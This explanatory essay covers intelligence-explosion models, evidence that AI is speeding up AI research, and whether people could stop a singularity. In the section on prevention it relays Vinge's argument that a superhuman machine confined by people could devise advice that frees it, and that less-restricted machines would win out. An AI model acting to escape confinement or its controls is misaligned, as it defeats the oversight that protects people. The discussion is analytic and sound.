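When r is below 1, the feedback fades and progress slows, but it does not stop. If λ = 0.7, β = 1 and software quality now doubles every 4.5 months, the doubling time grows to 9 months after a tenfold improvement and to three years after a thousandfold one. Any ceiling on progress has to come from something the equation leaves out.

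Ord uses r for a different quantity, the power of A in the equation dA/dt = kAʳ. In terms of the research equation, that power is 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 whenever λ/β does, but the two numbers can differ considerably. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 2 and the power is 1.3. From here on, r means the ratio λ/β.

### A worked example

In their example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates from three fields of AI research, so r is about 1.39. They assume that software improvements currently double training efficiency every 4.5 months, that AI has just taken over all the research, and that neither computing power nor data limits it.

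1. A doubling time of 4.5 months is a growth rate of (ln 2)/4.5, or 0.154 per month.
2. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), which is A^0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies it by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
3. Solving the equation puts infinity at 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 17 months.
4. When a fraction s of that time has passed, the pace is 1/(1 − s) times what it was at the start.

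| Months since full automation | Share of the time to infinity | Pace compared with the start | Software quality compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8.3 | 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 15.0 | 90% | 10 | 370 |
| 16.5 | 99% | 100 | 130,000 |
| 16.63 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 49 million |

The pace has only doubled halfway through the period, and it is ten times the original after nine tenths of it. Most of the improvement comes in the last few weeks, where the equation is least reliable.

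Chan and colleagues also arrive at about 17 months, but as the time it takes for the pace to increase tenfold. They assume that the first doubling takes a full 4.5 months, even though research speeds up during that time. On that assumption, the pace becomes infinite after 19 months, as Li and colleagues calculate.

The value of λ is suspiciously high. Economists usually take it to be at most 1, whereas 1.40 means that doubling the workforce makes research 2.6 times as productive. Solomonoff suggested a reason why λ might exceed 1 for AI. Scientists have to communicate through speech, while the parts of one large machine can share everything they know, so a machine with n times the capacity might be far more than n times as productive. But the estimates come from human researchers, to whom this argument does not apply.

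The same r can also give different dates. If λ were 1 and β were 0.72, r would still be 1.39, but infinity would come after 23 months instead of 17. The date is even more sensitive when r is close to 1. At r = 1.05 and the original β, infinity would be nearly 11 years away.

Chan and colleagues interpret infinitely good software as the point where the model breaks down, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. They think r must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches physical limits. They also note that economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than anything in the table.

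Like other hyperbolas, the model may still fit well for a time before it stops working. Sandberg observes that economists have often overlooked this and chosen equations that rule out explosive growth because infinite values seemed unrealistic.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Under the research equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by a finite date. Ord shows that this is specific to that equation. Suppose software improves by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third, and so on. This growth is faster than any exponential, and after a year the software is about 310 times as good as it was at the start. But the total improvement is finite at every date, because only a finite number of months have passed.

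The same can happen in a continuous model. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because large groups share ideas a little better, then

dA/dt = kA log A

Its solution is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003 because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world.

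Ord's main objection to the continuous equations is that they treat feedback as instantaneous. In the equations, a slightly better system contributes to research immediately, but in practice somebody has to build, train and test it first. A minimum generation time, the shortest time one feedback cycle can take, therefore rules out singular growth.

To see what a singularity would require, let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Ord's theorem states that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

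1. The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
2. The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grow beyond every limit.

The first condition is the harder one to meet, because rounds can keep getting shorter while their total time still grows without limit. If the nth round takes 1/n years, for example, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit. If it takes 1/n² years, infinitely many rounds fit into about 20 months. The condition on gains is easier to meet, since they can even shrink as long as their sum has no limit.

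Two of Ord's examples show how little it may matter in practice whether growth is mathematically singular. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after four rounds, or 25 months, it has 620 digits. This growth is not singular, because A is still finite at every date. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular, because A reaches infinity after about 101 years, yet A takes nine and a half years to increase by just 10. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen without singular growth, and proving that growth is singular would not show that anything dramatic will happen soon.

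Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion by adding a delay to the research equation, so that new software joins the research workforce only after a fixed time. Any delay, however short, removes the infinity, but growth is still explosive by ordinary standards. With a delay of three months and the values of λ and β above, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that was a million times better than at the start would be a trillion times better roughly half a year later.

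Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero, and he considers the following course plausible:

1. Human researchers produce steady exponential progress.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each round, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach a minimum length, and growth settles into a new, much faster exponential.
4. Capability nears a ceiling, and growth levels off.

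The third phase could be very fast. If each round doubled the quality of software and took at least a month, software could improve up to about 4,000-fold a year. But progress could stop well below the limits of intelligence. The best possible neural network may be much worse than the best possible mind, and the available data may leave out what some skills require. Ord also doubts that unlimited computing efficiency would make today's kinds of systems good at work that is hard to grade clearly.

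Feedback can matter even if it doesn't change the shape of the curve. If AI simply made research ten times as fast, ten years of progress would happen in one year.

### How chance spreads the date

The worked example gives a single date, but discoveries arrive irregularly. Li and colleagues model this by making each improvement arrive after a random wait, which gets shorter on average as the software gets better. They prove that, with improvements of this kind, the threshold is unchanged, so reaching infinity is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. But the single date becomes a range, whose width depends on how much progress each improvement brings.

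They also ask how soon an observer could detect acceleration. The observer sees every improvement as it happens, and knows the starting pace and how much each improvement would quicken it. After a set number of improvements, the observer must decide whether progress is accelerating or steady, with at most a 5 percent chance of error in either case. The table uses the same λ, β and starting pace as before, and times are averages in months unless it gives a range.

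| Size of each improvement | Time to infinity | Range covering 90% of cases | Improvements needed for detection | Time until detection | Time left after detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress consists of many small steps, short and long waits between steps average out, and the observer notices the acceleration with most of the time still left. With a few large steps, the date is very uncertain and the observer notices late. For example, if each improvement doubles the software's quality, research is already more than ten times as fast by the time the observer can be confident that it is accelerating.

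Real observers would do worse. They see published papers and finished products, don't know the exact starting pace, and would check repeatedly instead of once. Li and colleagues also stress that the size of a typical improvement, which nobody has measured, is a free choice in their model, and that their dates are not forecasts.

Even when r is known exactly, watching the process for longer doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the remaining time relative to its average. For improvements that double the software's quality, Li and colleagues conclude that people would have to start a twelve-month response while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to be 95 percent sure of finishing in time. In the worked example, the expected doubling time is already down to 4.5 months on the day AI takes over all the research, so they would have to start before then.

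Uncertainty about r widens the range of dates much further. In one illustration, Li and colleagues give r a 74 percent chance of being above 1. If it is, the median time to infinity is about 17 months, with a 15 percent chance that it takes more than five years. The long waits come from values of r just above 1, where growth accelerates so slowly that it looks steady for years.

A more basic difficulty, according to Ord, is that a limited stretch of data can't show whether growth will reach infinity unless we know the form of the equation, because returns could strengthen or weaken later. Returns above 1 are some evidence of an explosion, but he recommends also tracking how far generation times can fall. Doubling times are no substitute, because they shrink whenever each round brings a larger gain, even if the rounds take just as long.

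### Three feedback loops

AI can contribute to better AI in several ways, and each has its own generation time. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three loops:

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay in each round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | The algorithms, data and code that run on existing chips | About three months to train a leading model |
| Chip design | The computing power of each chip | Many months for a new design to reach factories and full production |
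| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build a new factory |

Differences in the length of a round add up over many rounds. A thousandfold improvement takes about ten doublings. If each round brought one doubling and rounds never got shorter, the software loop, with three-month rounds, would need two and a half years. A chip loop with one-year rounds would need ten years, and a factory loop with three-year rounds would need thirty.

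Within each loop, some steps are much quicker than others. An AI agent can take seconds to rewrite the code that connects it to its tools, while designing a successor to the machines that print today's finest chips could take decades. Ord doubts that an agent could improve much by rewriting this code while its underlying model stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which improved only such code, made useful but limited gains.

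Three months is not a fixed minimum for software either. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training, and more efficient methods can bring a new model to a given level sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses training time as a possible bottleneck. According to Ord, its analysis includes systems that speed up the training of their successors, which would shorten every later round, but it does not suggest that this could continue forever. Efficiency gains also shorten the generation time only if developers keep the amount of training the same. If they use each gain to train a larger model for the same three months, the improvements get bigger but arrive no more often.

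The loops can also strengthen one another. Sandberg describes an economic model in which knowledge and capital together produce explosive growth, although neither could alone. Chips are a form of capital, so software progress that would fade on a fixed number of chips might accelerate if AI also helped produce more chips. The combined process would be slower than a software explosion because it would have to wait for factories.

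### Evolved, emulated and trained systems

The route to human-level AI determines which kind of system enters these feedback loops first. Nobody has measured generation times for evolved or emulated minds, so the times below are inferences from how people would make such minds.

The time per round of improvement is best known for trained systems, where a full round currently takes about three months. Smaller improvements come in between, and AI could shorten the full round.

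For emulations, the slow step is scanning the first brain, but nobody would have to repeat it, and copying the result would take little time. A change that made an emulation more efficient might go into use within days, since researchers would only have to check that the emulation still behaved the same way. A change meant to make it more intelligent would need longer tests. If an emulation had to do six months of research to show whether the change had helped, that round of improvement would take six months at normal human speed and about 18 days at ten times that speed. Emulations might therefore have a fast feedback loop for efficiency, while there was still waste to remove, and a slower one for intelligence.

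An evolved system could have the shortest generations of all, in Ord's sense of the time needed to turn better systems into a better way of making systems, rather than a generation of the evolving population. People would probably produce a mind by evolution only once they could replay roughly a billion years of evolution in one year. At that speed, the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees would pass in about two days. If further selection raised intelligence at a similar rate, each large step might take days. But selection would need tests that distinguish between minds more capable than the people who set the tests, and any test that involved real experiments would run at the speed of the outside world.

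The first route's generation time might not matter for long. Emulated or evolved researchers could switch to machine learning if it offered faster progress, and each round of improvement would then take as long as training does. Once they had used up the available software improvements, all three kinds of system would also depend on the same chip factories.

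## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic also estimates that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Chan and colleagues also report that by September, AI systems at OpenAI were routinely completing research tasks that would take the company's staff days.

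These figures measure different things. The share of code counts lines, regardless of who decided what the code should do. The 26 percent covers pieces of research work, but Anthropic used its own models to rate them. The length of a task shows how big a job a system can finish, not how often it succeeds or whether the result matters.

Even if AI did the 26 percent instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if people did the rest at their old speed. Any larger speedup has to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead.

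The effect of full automation could be much larger. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words) per day. In one set of research tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. If a researcher's working day takes that many tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, whereas leading AI companies now employ thousands. The range is 2 million to 200 million if the number of tokens is wrong by a factor of ten either way. But the estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power to run than today's.

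### Why more code is not the same as more progress

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic believes this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work on their own for longer.

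Thomas Kwa of METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked out what eight times as much code could mean for research. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else. Kwa uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to the power of its share and multiplies the results. Research output then rises by a factor of

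8⁰·⁵ ≈ 2.8

Kwa finds that other standard formulas also give more than 2 if a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The Cobb–Douglas formula gives 1.7 if coding took only a quarter of the time, and 2 if it took half the time but half of the new code is worthless.

Code written with AI may be worth less than older code. One guess, in a post on Redwood Research's blog, is that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A commenter objected that developers at good companies remain responsible for the quality of what they add. But passing tests doesn't guarantee quality. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench.

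People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of the work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR suspects that even these answers are too high. That month, it also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and cited earlier research showing that people judge such effects badly.

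### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they lacked unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

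METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The table shows how much faster progress has been since October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
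| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

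METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. If the pace has risen to only 1.3 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.24 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI still cannot make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". AI's role in this acceleration is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but people are still in charge of most of the process.

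The cause matters because AI progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. Around that time, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and put more effort into reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. In another analysis, Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of four measures, a machine learning test that allows only five attempts and no external tools, and suggests that developers may not have trained their models for such conditions. Scores on an index can therefore rise faster partly because developers concentrate on the skills it measures.

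Outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at 80 percent. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR itself had difficulty interpreting the removed evidence, much of which had several plausible explanations. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, but Anthropic offered one member of the team a job during the process. The member declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

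Other evidence suggests that the estimate is roughly right. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

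The acceleration surprised even well-informed observers such as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Someone who looks only at public models could still see steady progress apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos.

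### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates by how much. (Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

1. Models improve through better algorithms and larger training runs. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
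2. Finding better algorithms takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally in a Cobb–Douglas function, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in pace, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the contribution from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore puts it at perhaps 10 times today.

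The first step is consistent with Epoch AI's figures. If each year training computation grows 3.6-fold and algorithms normally become three times as efficient, algorithms would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast as usual to double the combined growth rate.

The second step is less secure because the result depends heavily on the weights given to labour and computing power. If labour counted for 70 percent and computing power for 30 percent, labour would have to increase by a factor of only about 2.7 to 4.8. With the weights reversed, the factor would be 10 to 39. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to her estimate, but these reports have the same weaknesses as other surveys.

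Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people.

### Are the returns to research high enough?

We can't infer from the speed-up so far whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research. That depends on whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three areas of AI research, using the number of different authors who had published in each area as a measure of labour. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. If these are right, progress would keep accelerating in all three areas.

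The uncertainty is large, however. Chan and colleagues report 90 percent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last lies entirely above 1. If ideas get harder to find at the average rate in these data (β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes 54 percent longer than the one before when r is 0.38, and 79 percent less time when r is 3.21.

Chan and colleagues discuss several ways these estimates could be wrong. Counting authors leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, while defining the field too broadly includes people who contributed nothing. If the number of people left out or wrongly included grew at a different rate from the rest, the estimate of r will be too high or too low.

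A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same period. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Some of the gains credited to research may therefore have depended on the extra computing power. If so, r would be lower on a fixed number of chips than the historical estimates.

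The estimates of r could also be too low because they mostly ignore improvements made after a model's main training, including better tools. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, but a genius may do work that no number of mediocre researchers could. If so, gains in capability would add more to research than the estimates assume.

### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

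AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If software alone is to sustain the feedback, a growing AI workforce has to work with roughly the same chips. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, the economists' term for how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how much faster progress becomes as labour increases, assuming that labour and computing power start out equally important and that computing power stays fixed.

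| Research labour | Elasticity 2 (easy to substitute) | Elasticity 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | Elasticity 0.5 (hard to substitute) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times as much | 4.3 times as fast | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times as much | 30 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |
| 1,000 times as much | 266 times | 32 times | 2.0 times |

When extra researchers can't easily make up for a lack of computing power, even an unlimited number of them can at most double the pace of progress, because most would be waiting for chips.

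There is limited evidence on which case is realistic. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined the question in 2025, and according to Chan and colleagues, the answer depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Suppose testing a new idea takes 1 percent of the computation used in a leading training run. If leading runs become ten times as large, each test needs ten times as much computation, and the same chips can run only a tenth as many tests. The available data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion under these conditions. More efficient algorithms would not remove the problem, because they reduce the computation needed for training and for experiments by the same proportion.

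People who expect research labour to overcome the shortage point out that experiments need not grow this way. Scaling laws already let developers predict the results of large training runs from very small ones, and more research could improve these predictions. Researchers could also choose methods that need fewer experiments, or find improvements by reasoning alone. The main difficulty is that some ideas that work well in small models fail in large ones.

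METR's assessment offers some indirect evidence. If Anthropic's algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, as Cotra estimates, labour has already achieved at least as much as the last column allows. But computing power for experiments may also have grown faster than before. Outsiders don't know how much Anthropic spends on experiments, so they cannot tell whether labour substituted for computing power or researchers had more of it.

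### Data, resistant tasks and long training runs

Even with enough chips, models need something to learn from. Internet text may run short, and people may struggle to provide useful examples for systems that outperform them. This is less of a problem for AI research, because an AI agent can change a training method, run it, and see whether the result is better.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI researchers can also produce much of the improvement in data. His *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes a study comparing public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in basic training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate artificial text, which did not require expertise in fields such as medicine or law. AI could take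 over this work without first mastering those fields. However, the study covers only public data, and leading developers also pay human experts for examples they don't publish.

Some research tasks may also resist automation, and a few of these could hold up all the others. In July 2026, Davidson and three co-authors modeled research on both software and hardware and found that automation could still lead to explosive growth if it advanced quickly enough in both. This answers the objection in principle, but nobody has measured which tasks will resist automation longest or how much they would slow the rest.

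Long training runs are probably the most important step that extra labour can't easily shorten, and it is unclear how far developers can get around them. They may limit how far Ord's generation time can fall. Even if AI made researchers ten times as fast, the three-month wait might hardly change, and progress would then speed up only if each new model brought a larger improvement.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence is consistent with a software-driven intelligence explosion, but that AI had not yet made research productive enough to start one. They draw on a 2026 paper that defines the threshold as self-sustaining acceleration, the point at which AI could keep accelerating its own progress even if the human workforce and the supply of chips stopped growing. METR's doubling does not meet this definition because Anthropic's training computation was still growing.

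### Is the feedback loop too weak?

Ramez Naam thinks AI is a long way from that threshold. He estimates that the feedback loop would need to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. He published this estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026, six weeks before METR's assessment.

A feedback loop is just strong enough to sustain itself if each improvement in AI leads, through the research the improved AI does, to another of the same size. At a fifth of that strength, an initial gain of 10 percent would lead to further gains of 2 percent, 0.4 percent and so on, for a total of 12.5 percent. At a tenth, the total would be 11.1 percent. In both cases AI would help to improve itself, but the effect would soon fade.

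If Naam's measure of strength were the same as r, it would put r between 0.1 and 0.2, below all three of Ho and Whitfill's intervals. But r describes what would happen if AI did all the research. People still lead most of it, so any measurement of today's loop would give a lower figure.

Naam argues that real research is harder than the tests on which AI does well, and that large increases in AI's scores bring much smaller increases in useful results. Developers also need exponentially more resources to keep up the current pace, so part of each improvement in AI may go towards preventing a slowdown. Naam saw no sign of runaway progress, though he expects AI to advance extremely fast compared with other technologies. He admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

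METR's assessment weakens the claim that progress is not accelerating, at least for Anthropic, but it does not refute the rest of the argument. Cotra agrees with Naam that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the pace, and her tenfold estimate depends on that premise. A single doubling fits a weak feedback loop that sped up research once, but it could also be the start of hyperbolic growth.

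In a November reply to other sceptics, Patel addressed the gap between tests and real research. He agrees that today's systems are worse than people at almost everything and that their limited ability to learn makes them less useful at work. But computers can check many results in AI research, as they can in mathematics. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also expects improvements to spread from one field to another, as the transformer did after researchers first developed it for translation. Even AI that was good at little besides AI research could then produce systems with much broader abilities.

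Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that most of the work of building general AI is turning a vague goal into something a computer can score, without letting the system cheat. Patel's examples answer this only in part. Predicting unseen text is easy to score and has guided progress for years, but a low error does not show that a model can choose a worthwhile research question. Patel's argument succeeds if such judgement improves along with the abilities that are easy to measure, but if people have to keep supplying it, it becomes one of the tasks that limit how fast AI can develop.

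### Measurements that could settle the dispute

Knowing whether AI's contribution to the pace of progress keeps growing, after allowing for additional chips and staff, would help settle the disagreement between Naam and his opponents. Another year of rising test scores would not, because both sides expect fast progress. If the loop is as weak as Naam thinks, progress should return towards its old rate whenever chips and staff stop growing faster. If r is well above 1, each generation of AI should speed up research by more than the last as automation nears completion.

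To estimate r properly, researchers need to know how AI companies divide their spending between human staff, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want companies to report these figures, along with the share of research that AI does and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. Companies could also give similar research teams different amounts of computing power, or different numbers of AI agents, and compare how much each team improved a model. These tests would show directly how well labour can replace chips. Repeating them at several model sizes would show whether useful experiments have to grow along with training runs.

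Public contests can provide evidence outside companies' control. METR has examined the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and separated the improvements made by people from those made by AI agents. But an improvement to a small model may not work in a large one. METR has also looked for faster discovery in mathematics, computer security and algorithms.

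Test scores are likely to become less useful for this purpose. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Once models solve nearly every problem in a test, their scores can hardly rise further, even if the models are improving faster than ever. The computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance can, in practice, keep falling, so it would be a better guide to whether AI is still accelerating its own development.

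## Could people prevent or delay it?

Even a runaway feedback loop would need people to build it and supply it with chips and power. Several companies are trying to automate AI research, so preventing a singularity would mean stopping them and anyone who might take their place.

### The argument from competition

Vinge (1993) thought people could not prevent or delay the singularity. He expected progress towards it to continue even if every government understood the danger and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that advances in automation bring economic, military and even artistic advantages, so forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

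He also doubted that people could build superhuman machines and keep them confined. A machine that thought a million times faster than its captors would have years of its own time to come up with advice that would also free it. Designers could build rules of conduct into the machine instead, but Vinge thought that rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than machines without them, and that competition would favour the less restricted ones. He believed that people could influence how the process starts, though he admitted that the right way to do so might not be obvious.

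Chalmers heard similar reasoning at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets and staff agreed that their government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

AI companies now face the same problem, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Their leaders increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, but slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated than if neither did. The table gives invented scores for how much a company values each outcome.

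| The company's choice | Its rival pauses | Its rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if it expects to control what it builds | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if it fears losing control of what it builds | 2 | 1 |

A company that expects to stay in control does better by racing whatever its rival does, as Vinge assumed, but one that fears losing control does better by pausing if its rival pauses too. If q is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 3q on average to the fearful company and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so pausing is better when q is above one half. When companies fear losing control, competition therefore no longer rules out a pause, but they need a way to check on each other.

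### Do technologies arrive as soon as they can?

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes a broader case for inevitability. It argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have already largely fixed which technologies people will develop, and in what order, and that any obstacles people put in the way "will only delay the inevitable". Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work.

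Much of their evidence comes from simultaneous inventions. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for making aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both ran jet engines in 1937 without knowing of each other's work. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Kelly (2010) recounts that the psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists of such discoveries and studied 1,546 cases. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

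These cases show that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had given up, Gray would have given us the telephone. The cases are much weaker evidence about whether a ban could work, because nobody was trying to stop the telephone. Lists of inventions also leave out everything people could have invented but didn't.

Barnett and colleagues also point to separate civilisations that developed the same technologies, such as the Aztecs and the Spanish, who both had irrigation, currency and professional armies. Luke Drago, the co-founder of another AI company, replies with counterexamples in *Technocalvinism*. Mesoamericans built wide, paved roads and put wheels on toys, but never used wheels for transport. The ancient Greeks made a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens, and nobody built anything as complex for well over a thousand years. A technology can therefore arrive very late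 even when people have everything they need to make it. But all these technologies eventually spread, so the examples are better evidence for delay than for prevention.

Drago's stronger complaint is that no evidence could refute the theory. If people hold a technology back, the theory's defenders can say that the technology did not offer a decisive advantage. But Barnett and colleagues have already said that AI does offer such an advantage, so a ban on AI that lasted for many decades would count against the theory.

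Their prediction is also about automating human work, which could happen without a singularity.

### Unwillingness and misfortune

Chalmers's conclusion that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters" depends on what he means by a capacity. If people have the capacity to do something, are sufficiently motivated and are in reasonably favourable circumstances, he assumes that they will do it. Something can therefore prevent them from using the capacity in only two ways:

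- Motivational defeaters take away the motive or provide a stronger one against acting. People might lose interest in creating human-level AI, or governments might use laws, money or military force to prevent it.
- Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a global war, a technological disaster or a shortage of energy.

Chalmers does not define a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make his conclusion trivial. His conclusion is still conditional on the absence of defeaters, and it does not include a probability that they will be absent. If someone thinks superintelligence is 90 percent likely without defeaters, but sees a 40 percent chance of a lasting defeater, their overall probability is 54 percent.

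Something could prevent or delay the singularity at any stage, even after machines surpass people. Machines might decide that creating more intelligent successors was against their own interests, or stop others from creating them. Chalmers accepts that a single machine eager to create successors might be enough to bring about the singularity if it came first, but machines that came before it might be able to control it.

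He thought active prevention was entirely possible but doubted that it could succeed indefinitely. People trying to break a ban need to succeed only once, so the ban is less likely to hold the longer it has to last. If a ban has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it has a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years but only a 37 percent chance of lasting a hundred.

### Technologies that people have held back

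History contains both failures and partial successes. Barnett and colleagues discuss most of the following cases:

| Technology | Attempt to restrain it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Printing, 15th and 16th centuries | Catholic monarchies required licences and censored books | Protestantism continued to grow |
| Industrial machinery, early 19th century | Britain banned exports | Smugglers took the designs abroad |
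| Strong encryption, 1990s | The United States classed it as a munition | The effort collapsed within five years as software spread online |
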